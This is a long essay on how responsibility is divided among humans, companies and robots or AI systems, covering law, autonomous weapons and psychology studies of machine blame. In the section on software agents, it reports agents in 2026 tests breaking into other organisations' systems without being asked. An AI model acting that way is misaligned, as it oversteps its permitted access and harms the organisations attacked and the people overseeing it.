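Suppose a pharmacy robot recommends whether to release a drug, and a pharmacist makes the final decision. In this invented example, the robot recommends release half the time, and the pharmacist agrees with it 90 per cent of the time, whichever way it goes. Someone who didn't know the recommendation could only guess the decision, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Someone who knew it could predict the decision 90 per cent of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The pharmacist's share of responsibility is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total, which is 0.47 / 1, or 47 per cent.

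The pharmacist's share is surprisingly large given that she overrules the robot only one time in ten, but rare events can carry a lot of information. Her share would be 0 per cent if she always agreed with the robot and 100 per cent if she ignored it and tossed a coin.

Those extremes show why this share does not measure moral fault either. A pharmacist who carefully checked every recommendation and found them all correct would have a share of 0, while one who recklessly risked patients' lives would have the maximum. An operator in a test car who never looked up from her phone would also have a share of 0, because she would add nothing to what the software did, even though her neglect is what the prosecutor would complain about.

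Douer and Meyer present their figure as a measure of causal responsibility, and it is useful for checking claims about human oversight. If a hospital says that a pharmacist makes the decisions but her share over the past year was 2 per cent, the robot is making nearly all of them in practice. The hospital would then need to find out whether she agreed with the robot or had stopped checking. But because the measure averages over many decisions, it cannot show how responsible she was for a particular death.

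### A jury's percentages

Courts also use numbers to divide responsibility. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

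Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company 33 per cent responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67 per cent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award against Tesla included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Together these equal Tesla's 33 per cent share of the plaintiffs' losses, which the jury valued at roughly $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

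The jury's percentages differ from both measures above. They have to add up to 100, so raising Tesla's share lowers McGee's. They also depend on what each party should have done. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, McGee's search for his phone would get a score of 1, and Tesla's design might too if a better one would have prevented the crash. The jury also had to compare the conduct of a driver who took his eyes off the road with that of a company that had sold him a system he trusted too much.

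No formula produces a figure such as 33 per cent, and another jury might have chosen 20 or 50. This makes results less consistent, but the jurors could consider warnings, carelessness and motives, which the formulas leave out. Although the jury held Tesla only one-third responsible, the company faces a bill of almost twice the victims' entire losses, because punitive damages depend on how badly it behaved.

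The figures may still change. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, asked the court to throw out the verdict, objecting that it would give carmakers a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned. Failing that, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, or about $128 million counting only Tesla's share of the compensation.

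Herzberg's family settled, so no jury divided the responsibility for her death. The criminal case against Vasquez could not divide it either, because a criminal court decides whether a defendant is guilty and cannot assign 40 per cent of the guilt to her and the rest to Uber.

### Robot soldiers and meaningful human control

Asaro expected robot soldiers to bring robot ethics to public attention sooner than any other kind of robot. He thought armies would most want them for fighting in cities, where soldiers face great danger and tanks and aircraft are of limited use. It is also hardest to tell fighters from civilians in cities. A human soldier follows rules of engagement about when he may fire, but he interprets them with vast background knowledge. He knows, for instance, that a man running towards a checkpoint may be running away from something.

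Asaro noted that armies had tried to deal with this by keeping "humans in the loop", meaning that a responsible person decides what to fire at and when. But he expected growing pressure to automate those decisions too.

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has much control. Suppose a robot sentry picks out a target and an operator has four seconds to decide, from a blurred image, whether to approve the shot. He has no real basis for choosing. This is one reason campaigners and diplomats began to speak of "meaningful human control".

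The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly in 2018 by setting two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

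Suppose a commander posts a robot sentry at a city checkpoint to stop armed attackers without harming civilians. The robot identifies weapons by their shape, and a boy walks up carrying a metal pipe. If the robot fires, the system has failed to track the commander's reasons, because it responded to the pipe's shape and not to whether the boy was a threat. Requiring an operator's approval would not fix this if he had only four seconds and a blurred image, since he would usually approve whatever the robot proposed. A slower robot that called a soldier over to look might fix the problem.

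Suppose the engineers know that the robot confuses pipes with rifles, but they believe the army will use it only in open desert. The commander knows that the street is full of children but believes the robot can recognise a rifle. Neither the engineers nor the commander understand both the robot and the situation where it is operating, so the tracing condition may fail even though they are all intelligent and well-meaning. The army could have met the condition by making sure the commander learned about the robot's limits before deploying it.

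One of these conditions can be met without the other. In Tempe the car did not track Uber's own reasons, since nobody at Uber wanted it to hit pedestrians. But the tracing condition was arguably met, because Vasquez had learned about the system's limits in training and knew that watching the road was her responsibility. Some of Uber's managers probably met it as well. This result seems right, since some people could fairly be held accountable even though the car was poorly controlled.

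One difficulty is deciding which reasons a system should track. A commander may want to terrorise a neighbourhood, and a robot that did this efficiently would respond very well to his wishes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid counting this as meaningful control by requiring the system to track relevant moral reasons. But somebody must then decide which moral reasons are relevant before anyone can judge whether a weapon is under meaningful control, and opposing armies may disagree about them.

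### Following orders

Asaro's remark about soldiers who were "following orders" is wrong as a statement of the law, though it is partly true of whom international courts prosecute, since they tend to concentrate on leaders.

At Nuremberg, a defendant who had followed superior orders could receive a lighter punishment but could not be acquitted on that ground. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. A soldier accused of a war crime can use superior orders as a defence if he had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always counts as manifestly unlawful.

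National courts have sometimes punished the subordinate and not the superior. In 1971 an American court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. He said he had been following the orders of his captain, Ernest Medina. Another court martial acquitted Medina later that year.

The law makes each soldier a possible check on the people above him. If a commander orders a platoon to shoot prisoners, every member has a legal duty to refuse. Robots have no such duty, and 30 of them given the same order will all fire unless somebody has programmed them not to. Replacing soldiers with robots therefore removes people who might have prevented the crime, as well as people whom a court could punish for it. The operator asked to pass on the order still has a duty to refuse, but the commander needs only one person willing to obey.

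Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they have not agreed on a binding treaty specifically about such weapons. The group of experts that leads the talks works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. Its mandate is to draw up elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for a binding treaty by that year.

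Much of the argument is about what kind of human control to require. The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room for weapons that select their own targets. Drafts in the Geneva talks have used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments can agree to wording like this more easily than to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, partly because each government can decide what is appropriate in a given context.

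### Software agents that broke into other systems

Similar questions about responsibility arose in 2026 over software with no robot body. During tests, AI companies' software agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. The agents had chosen many of the steps themselves, and the companies had not asked them to attack those organisations. The companies still had to explain what had happened, tighten their safeguards and answer questions from officials. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on earlier work that divides accountability into three phases. Someone gives an account of what she did, others question her about it, and they then reach a judgement, which may lead to sanctions. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in this process. An agent could plausibly help with the account by producing a record of its actions, and could perhaps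 answer questions about that record. But an agent with no money cannot compensate the organisation it broke into, and it cannot promise that the company will run its next test more carefully.

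## How law treats partial agents and robots

Asaro recommends starting from legal liability, partly because a court can decide who pays when a robot injures someone even if philosophers still disagree about moral theory. Courts also have long experience with people who are only partly responsible, such as children, and with harms that several parties caused together. He expects legal requirements to be the first thing that compels engineers to build ethical robots, and so to influence how those robots work.

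These are good reasons for anyone who wants to prevent harm and compensate victims. A judge can order a manufacturer to pay for the broken arm without deciding whether the robot was a moral agent. But Asaro also thinks the law can help people understand how robots gradually change from tools into agents. For that purpose, it matters whether courts treat some agents as partial because of what those agents can do, or only to decide who should pay.

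Asaro developed the argument in a 2007 workshop paper, *Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective*, and a 2012 book chapter, *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn*. Both start with robots as ordinary products and then consider robots that are more like agents acting for somebody else. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), he sounds less confident that existing law can cope. He describes two difficulties that are much worse in combination. A robot that keeps learning may do things nobody could have foreseen, and it acts on its own without being a person whom a court can hold liable. People can also use a hammer in unexpected ways, but someone injured with one can sue the person who used it.

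### Products, employees, children, animals and companies

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot takes a corner too fast and knocks over a visitor, who breaks her arm. Lawyers could compare the robot to a faulty product, an employee, a child, an animal or a company.

If the robot is a product, its manufacturer has to pay, but in most American states the visitor would first have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If someone at the factory had fitted the brakes badly, she would not need to show that anybody was careless. If she blamed the design, she would usually have to show that the maker could have foreseen the danger and reduced it at a reasonable cost. According to Asaro, courts ask whether the maker knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it, or whether the industry's usual practice would have revealed it. If the robot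 learned to speed up after delivery, the answer to all three questions might be no.

In Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots*, Asaro says product liability mostly applies to robots "as it always has", though some cases will be difficult. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* is more pessimistic, partly because people cannot reliably predict or explain what AI-based robots do. It proposes adding levels of care fixed in advance, so makers would presumably know how much testing was enough.

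The main argument for making manufacturers pay is economic. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) calls the manufacturer the "cheapest cost avoider", because the same software controls every robot in a fleet. Suppose 500 hospitals use the robot, and each could prevent collisions by spending £2,000 on corridor mirrors. The mirrors would cost £1 million in total, while the manufacturer could slow every robot down with a £50,000 software update. This is a good reason to make the manufacturer pay, but it applies equally to machines with no agency.

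If the robot is like an employee, the hospital pays, because employers are liable for harm their employees wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The visitor would have to prove that the employee was at fault and was doing the hospital's work at the time. In Asaro's example, a driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, and the employer is responsible. If the driver had taken the truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a "frolic", only the driver would be responsible.

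It is hard to say what would count as a frolic for a robot. A delivery robot might learn that the quickest way to the wards is through the staff car park, which is off limits. If a court called this detour a frolic, anyone the robot injured on the way could not collect from the hospital or the robot. The frolic rule makes sense for employees because they choose where to go and a victim can sue them. Legislators could make hospitals pay for any harm their robots cause, including on frolics, but this would apply the employer's duty to pay without showing that a robot resembles an employee.

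Asaro thinks children are the most promising comparison for robots. Parents in England and America generally pay for harm a child causes by accident only if they supervised the child badly, although many American states also make them pay limited sums for deliberate damage. The child can be liable too. In the English case of *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two fifteen-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers at school when a ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one of them in one eye. The Court of Appeal asked what an ordinary fifteen-year-old would have foreseen and found that the other girl was not liable, though an adult might have been.

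This standard depends on ability, but courts do not apply it consistently. American courts usually hold a child who drives a car or snowmobile to the adult standard because driving is dangerous and the people she might hit need protection, even though she is no better at foreseeing accidents when she drives. The minimum age of criminal responsibility also varies. It is ten in England and fourteen in Germany, although children in both countries presumably learn right from wrong at about the same age.

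The law treats animals differently according to how dangerous they are, even when they don't differ as moral agents. Asaro uses the example of an escaped tiger, whose keeper is strictly liable. The keeper has to pay for any harm the tiger does, and the victim needs to prove only that the tiger did it. With a dog, the victim often has to show that the owner knew it was dangerous or handled it carelessly, though many American states have dropped that requirement for bites.

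Some roboticists have suggested classing robots as wild or domesticated. Asaro asks how anyone would know that a robot was domesticated, or that it would stay that way once it began to learn. He also worries that strict liability for robots would make companies slow to sell useful ones. Insurance would help, but insurers need to estimate the risk. If each robot has a 1 in 500 chance of injuring someone in a year and an average injury costs £50,000, the expected cost is £100 per robot a year. If the insurer knows only that the chance is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50, the expected cost could be anything from £10 to £1,000, and the insurer might refuse to cover the robot.

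Under joint and several liability, the visitor could instead collect all her compensation from any one of the parties at fault. She would be more likely to get her money, since she could choose the richest. Asaro points out that large manufacturers might respond by preventing customers from modifying their robots, which would hold back hobbyists and open-source developers.

A company is a legal person, so a victim can sue it and collect damages from its own assets. She must prove much the same things as against a human defendant, usually by showing what the company's employees did. Companies can also commit crimes. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States over its emissions software and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. American prosecutors can generally attribute an employee's acts and intentions to the company if the employee was doing his job and meant at least partly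 to benefit the company.

Asaro describes a corporation as an abstract legal entity made up of socio-technical systems, and complains that corporations often behave as "moral juggernauts". Corporations are a useful precedent for people who want to give robots legal status, because legislators did not have to decide whether a corporation has a mind before making it a legal person. Corporations needed to own property, sign contracts and raise money from investors who did not want to risk everything they had. But a delivery robot, unlike a corporation, has no money to lose and no people who can change how it behaves unless somebody provides them.

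### Punishing a robot

In Fortune (2015), the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan quotes the English lord chancellor Edward Thurlow as saying that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The title of Asaro's 2012 chapter plays on this remark. A robot has a body to kick, but Asaro doubts that punishing it physically would achieve anything. Prison and physical punishment work on people who dislike pain, want to be free or fear death, and a robot may do none of these.

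It may also be unclear whom to punish. Asaro asks whether the legal subject would be one running copy of a program or all its copies. If a court ordered the hospital to scrap the robot that knocked over the visitor, another 499 robots with the same software would still take the same corner too fast. The court could order the manufacturer to correct all 500, but that would be a product recall, which doesn't require finding a robot guilty.

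Kaplan thinks people, corporations and intelligent machines can all be punished because they all have goals. Courts punish people by taking away things they want, such as liberty, and a court could similarly frustrate a machine's goals. For example, confining a delivery robot for a month after an accident would reduce the number of deliveries it made. But this would deter the robot only if it could connect the confinement with the accident and change its behaviour to avoid another one, and an engineer could change its behaviour without confining it.

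*Robot Criminals* proposes criminal liability only for a robot that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. Calling such a robot a criminal would express society's disapproval and might relieve some of the victim's distress. The manufacturer, trainer and owner would remain liable for their own crimes. This proposal is closer to Asaro's scale than the comparisons with products or tigers are, because the robot's liability would depend on its moral abilities. A court would still have to check that the reasons a robot gave were the ones it had acted on.

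### The European Union's product liability rules

European lawmakers have mostly treated robots as products. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that companies put on the market after that date, so earlier robots stay under the old rules.

The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim can therefore claim against the company that wrote the robot's navigation software as well as the one that built its wheels. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer.

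The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. But courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that her claim is probably right. This would help the hospital visitor, who cannot be expected to explain how a neural network set the robot's speed.

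Courts deciding whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The EU rules largely close Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation, because they make the manufacturer pay whether or not it deserves blame.

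A manufacturer can still avoid paying if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence. Some harm from learning robots could therefore go uncompensated. The directive also does little for someone who claims that the hospital carelessly used a robot that had no defect. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on national law.

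### Driverless cars in Britain and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides a driver's duties among several parties. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must also set safety principles aimed at making such cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

| Party | Main duty | Possible consequence of failure |
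|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or software developer | Ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally | Fines, orders to fix the problem, or loss of authorisation; withholding safety information can be a crime |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with no user in charge | Oversee the journey and deal with incidents | Fines or loss of its licence |
| User in charge | Stay fit to drive and take over when the car asks | Prosecution as the driver |

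While the car is driving itself, the user in charge is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate victims when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

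Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of the system depends on further regulations. The government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. Even then, the immunity would not cover a safety driver like the one in Tempe, because an experimental car that needs somebody to watch the road would not qualify as self-driving.

Asaro predicted in Communications of the ACM that the hardest cases would involve a driver who overrides a car because it seems to be doing something unsafe. Under the British scheme, a user who takes control becomes the driver again and loses her immunity. If she swerves to avoid a child the car had already detected and hits a cyclist, a court will have to judge whether she drove carelessly, without guidance from the Act on what a careful person would have done with half a second to decide.

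The Act only partly supports Asaro's prediction about legal pressure on engineers. Companies will have to build cars that obey traffic law and drive carefully, but the scheme does not require cars to reason about ethics. This fits his view that driving is morally simple, but offers less support for the hope that the law would push robots towards the upper end of his scale.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but they could not issue a ticket because nobody was behind the wheel. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can consider it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend the company's permits. The law sets no fine for the notice, so a human driver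 may lose more money over one illegal turn than Waymo does. However, action against Waymo's permit could affect its whole fleet.

### Electronic persons

In *Responsibility for AI*, Turner surveys rules from negligence to no-fault compensation and finds in each a tension between treating AI as an object and treating it as a subject. The European Parliament came close to treating AI as a subject in February 2017, when it passed a non-binding resolution asking the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options.

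More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against giving robots a legal status of their own. They said that the idea overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that none of the existing models of legal status would work. If robots had the status of natural persons, they could claim human rights such as dignity and pay. A robot with the status of a company, or one that held its money in a trust, would need people to represent and direct it.

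An electronic person would also need money to pay damages. Suppose a manufacturer puts £20,000 into a robot's account and the robot causes £100,000 of harm. If the robot alone is liable, the victim loses £80,000 and the manufacturer loses only the £20,000. If the manufacturer has to pay the rest, the robot's personhood achieves nothing that insurance could not. The proposal therefore gives manufacturers a new way to limit their losses unless another rule prevents this. Asaro feared something similar when he warned against treating robots as moral agents too early.

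In 2020 the European Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. According to *Forms of Robot Liability*, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not grant it either, and relied mainly on regulating how companies market certain AI systems.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators were concerned about more than robots. Even where a robot cannot be a legal person, the hospital, the manufacturer and their insurers can still dispute who pays for the visitor's arm.

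In 2022, the legal scholar Diana Mocanu proposed a middle way that she calls a gradient theory of legal personhood. She starts from Visa Kurki's view that personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties, and from the German idea of partial legal capacity. In Germany, for example, an unborn child can become an heir but cannot sign a contract. A robot might similarly have only a few legal capacities suited to its job.

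Mocanu's theory resembles Asaro's continuum and shows that legal personhood does not have to be all or nothing. But legislators can add to a robot's legal capacities without changing the robot. If they let a pharmacy robot hold money in January and enter into contracts in June, it would have more legal capacity in June even if its software had not changed. Similarly, lawmakers let an unborn child inherit, regardless of its ability to reason, because they want to be fair to children whose fathers die before they are born.

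### Legal effect without personhood

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), reject both personhood for AI and the idea that everything a machine does must match some person's intention. They argue that the law has always used intent to decide who is bound and who is to blame, not simply to describe what was in someone's mind. In the American case of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious.

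American law already applies this reasoning to machines. Statutes on electronic commerce recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review at the time. Suppose the pharmacy robot detects that insulin is running low and orders 200 doses at a high price. The hospital has to pay, even though no employee reviewed the order. According to Gervais and Nay, the hospital's decision to use such a system for purchasing provides the intention that the law requires.

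They separate an AI system's legal status from the question of whose conduct its actions count as, and both from governance. The pharmacy robot's order can count as the hospital's own even if the robot has no legal status. They also list factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. A court might treat the insulin order as intentional in a contract dispute but not in a criminal trial.

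This approach achieves most of what people wanted from electronic personhood, and it keeps liability with someone who can pay. It works less well where the law requires personal fault. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, describes a gap in German contract law when a software agent breaks a contract. The software cannot be liable, and if its operator can show that she broke no obligation herself, the other party bears the loss. Gervais and Nay's proposal could close that gap, but only if German courts or legislators treated the software's conduct as the operator's own.

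A machine can also get some of the benefits of personhood indirectly, by running a company. Gervais and Nay say that several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without constant human oversight. The company is a legal person even though the machine running it is not. The software controlling a fleet of delivery robots could therefore sign contracts and hold money through its company.

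### Ability or policy

Waltermann argues that lawmakers could hold robots legally responsible whatever the robots' abilities, because law is a human construct. European courts once put animals on trial, which supports her argument. In 1386 a court in Falaise, in northern France, had a sow hanged for killing a child. Waltermann adds that lawmakers could hold both a robot and the people behind it responsible, so that nobody could use the robot to avoid responsibility.

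Waltermann goes further and denies that there is any "real" agency for the law to match. Even readers who disagree with her can accept that legal status is poor evidence of moral agency. The sow was not a moral agent, however carefully the court followed its procedures. If courts can treat almost anything as an agent, treating something as a partial agent does not show that it is one.

The law Asaro draws on mostly provides a range of rules for allocating costs, not a continuum of agency. Children are the exception, because courts sometimes ask what a child of a certain age could have foreseen. The law on driverless cars also considers ability, but only the ability to drive. When a car becomes good enough to drive without supervision, British law moves duties from the person inside it to a company, not to the car.

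Parents stop being responsible for a child who grows up, but none of these statutes provides for reducing a manufacturer's liability because its robot has become better at weighing moral reasons. A court decision that did so would make the legal support for Asaro's scale much stronger. Under the EU directive, a robot's ability to develop in unexpected ways is a reason to keep its manufacturer liable.

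## How people judge the moral agency of robots

Patients, nurses and jurors may have their own opinions about whether a robot was at fault, regardless of what the law says. Asaro warned that people might blame robots to escape blame themselves. Psychologists have since asked people to rate machines as moral agents and to say whom they blame when a machine does harm.

### Between a plate and a person

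Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They recruited 975 people who reflected the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description.

Fourteen of the entities were AI systems. Five had bodies: the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged robot Spot, the robot puppy Jennie, the humanoid Sophia, and a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software. The other nine were the chatbots ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the image generator DALL-E, the task-performing program AgentGPT, and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Cicero. The comparison entities were an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate.

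Two questions measured moral agency on a scale from 0 to 100: how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Average scores ranged from 9.33 for the plate to 94.28 for the adult human. The Roomba scored lowest of the 14 AI systems, at 23.20, about the same as a crab. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, and the Tesla, at 54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee. All the AI systems scored well below a corporation.

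People therefore place robots between things and persons, as Asaro's scale does, but it is less clear that they are ranking moral maturity. The chimpanzee came third overall, ahead of the toddler, although many toddlers are learning rules about hitting and sharing. The question about harming a person may partly measure how much damage something can do. A chimpanzee or a car can seriously injure or kill someone, but a toddler is unlikely to. Ladak and colleagues also suggest that the severity of possible harm helps explain the Tesla's score. Cicero, which negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, had the highest score of any AI system for planning and self-control, but it scored higher than only the Roomba and AlphaZero on moral agency.

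Participants rated each entity separately, so nobody had to divide the blame for a crash between a Tesla and the company that made it. The corporation's high score therefore doesn't settle Asaro's worry, because it doesn't show whether people would blame a robot's manufacturer more than the robot.

### What makes a robot seem like a moral agent

Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) review 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*. They find that people's perceptions of a machine's moral agency depend partly on its appearance, how human its behaviour seems, and how researchers present it. These perceptions also depend on the person judging, whose age can matter, and on the setting, including the culture and whether the situation is military or otherwise high-stakes. They conclude that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines, which sounds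 much like Asaro's quasi-moral agents.

Few of these studies measured perceived moral agency directly, because researchers developed a direct measure only recently. Most relied on other signs, such as blame, which is uncertain evidence because someone who swears at a jammed printer probably does not think it has done wrong. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine communication, published a more direct scale in 2019. Respondents judge, among other things, whether a machine has a sense of right and wrong and whether it can do only what it is programmed to do.

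A direct measure may still pick up something other than moral agency. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants generally saw more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI, but the driver's choice affected their ratings more than whether the driver was human. They saw more moral agency in a driver who sacrificed a few people to save many. The human's and the AI's ratings did not differ significantly when both protected the person inside the car at the expense of more people outside. This suggests participants were partly rating how much they approved of the decision.

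### An argument with Robovie

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and play a scavenger-hunt game for a $20 prize. Robovie then miscounted what the student had found and refused to award the prize. Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

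In interviews afterwards, 26 of the 40 students (65 per cent) said that Robovie was at least partly to blame. On average, they held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine. These judgments agree with the survey by Ladak and colleagues, and they come from people who believed they had lost money to a robot. But all the participants were students, so the experiment provides no evidence about children and only limited evidence about other adults.

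Operators in another room controlled Robovie, as Time reported, and the researchers had planned its mistake. The students who blamed Robovie were therefore blaming a robot that had not made the decision, and they overlooked the people who had withheld the prize. This is a small version of what Asaro feared, though the students had no way of knowing that anyone else was involved. They might have stopped blaming Robovie if they had seen the control room.

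### Drivers and automated cars

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the standby driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020.

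When only the standby driver made a mistake, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. When both drivers made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The table shows the results of the second study, which had 382 participants. The figures for humans are estimates from the researchers' regression, and all the figures combine answers about blame and about who caused the death.

| Who was driving when nobody avoided the pedestrian | Rating of the machine | Rating of the human driver |
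|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 | No human driver |
| Machine, with a human on standby | 59.5 | About 70 |
| Human, with a machine on standby | 48.5 | About 73 |

Participants blamed a machine driving with a human on standby 16 points less than a machine driving alone, although both did exactly the same thing. The presence of a second driver does not fully explain this difference. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine's blame score was 68.0 with another machine on standby but 57.2 with a human on standby. Participants also rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not blaming the machine less because they expected less of it. However, in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, people blamed humans and machines about equally.

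The machine's rating also covered the company that made it, so both got less blame when a human shared the controls. The manufacturer benefits from having a human driver, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve carmakers, and that regulators might have to correct for this. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the responsibility on the driver, but it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

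Other experiments conflict on whether people are lenient towards machines. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe crash caused by a human. They blamed the automation and its designers more, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

### Whether blaming the machine lets people off

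To test Asaro's fear properly, researchers have to measure blame for people as well as for the machine. Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds did this in a 2006 experiment with a robot that helped people with a task. When the robot behaved more autonomously, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and themselves and one another less. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, this happened even when the autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

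A more recent experiment examined how people shift blame between parties, though it used generative AI rather than robots. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear any fault, and asked them to divide it again.

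Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 had put some fault on the AI at least once. One of them gave it 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data and wrote, "I also wouldn't put separate blame on Z Inc.", the company behind the system. Three other jurors all began by giving the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15, but they divided the AI's share in different ways:

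| Juror | Victim | Company | User | Where the AI's 15 per cent went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | All to the company |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | To everyone, in proportion to their earlier shares |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | To the victim and the user, along with some of the company's share |

If a victim lost $100,000 and the court reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, she could recover $90,000 under the first juror's division but only $75,000 under the third's.

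Jurors gave some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgements (73 per cent). If the neutral result is for the company to absorb the whole share, all of these judgements favoured the company. If the neutral result is a proportional division, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favoured the company, because a juror who divides the AI's share proportionally has not changed her view of how the company, the victim and the user compare.

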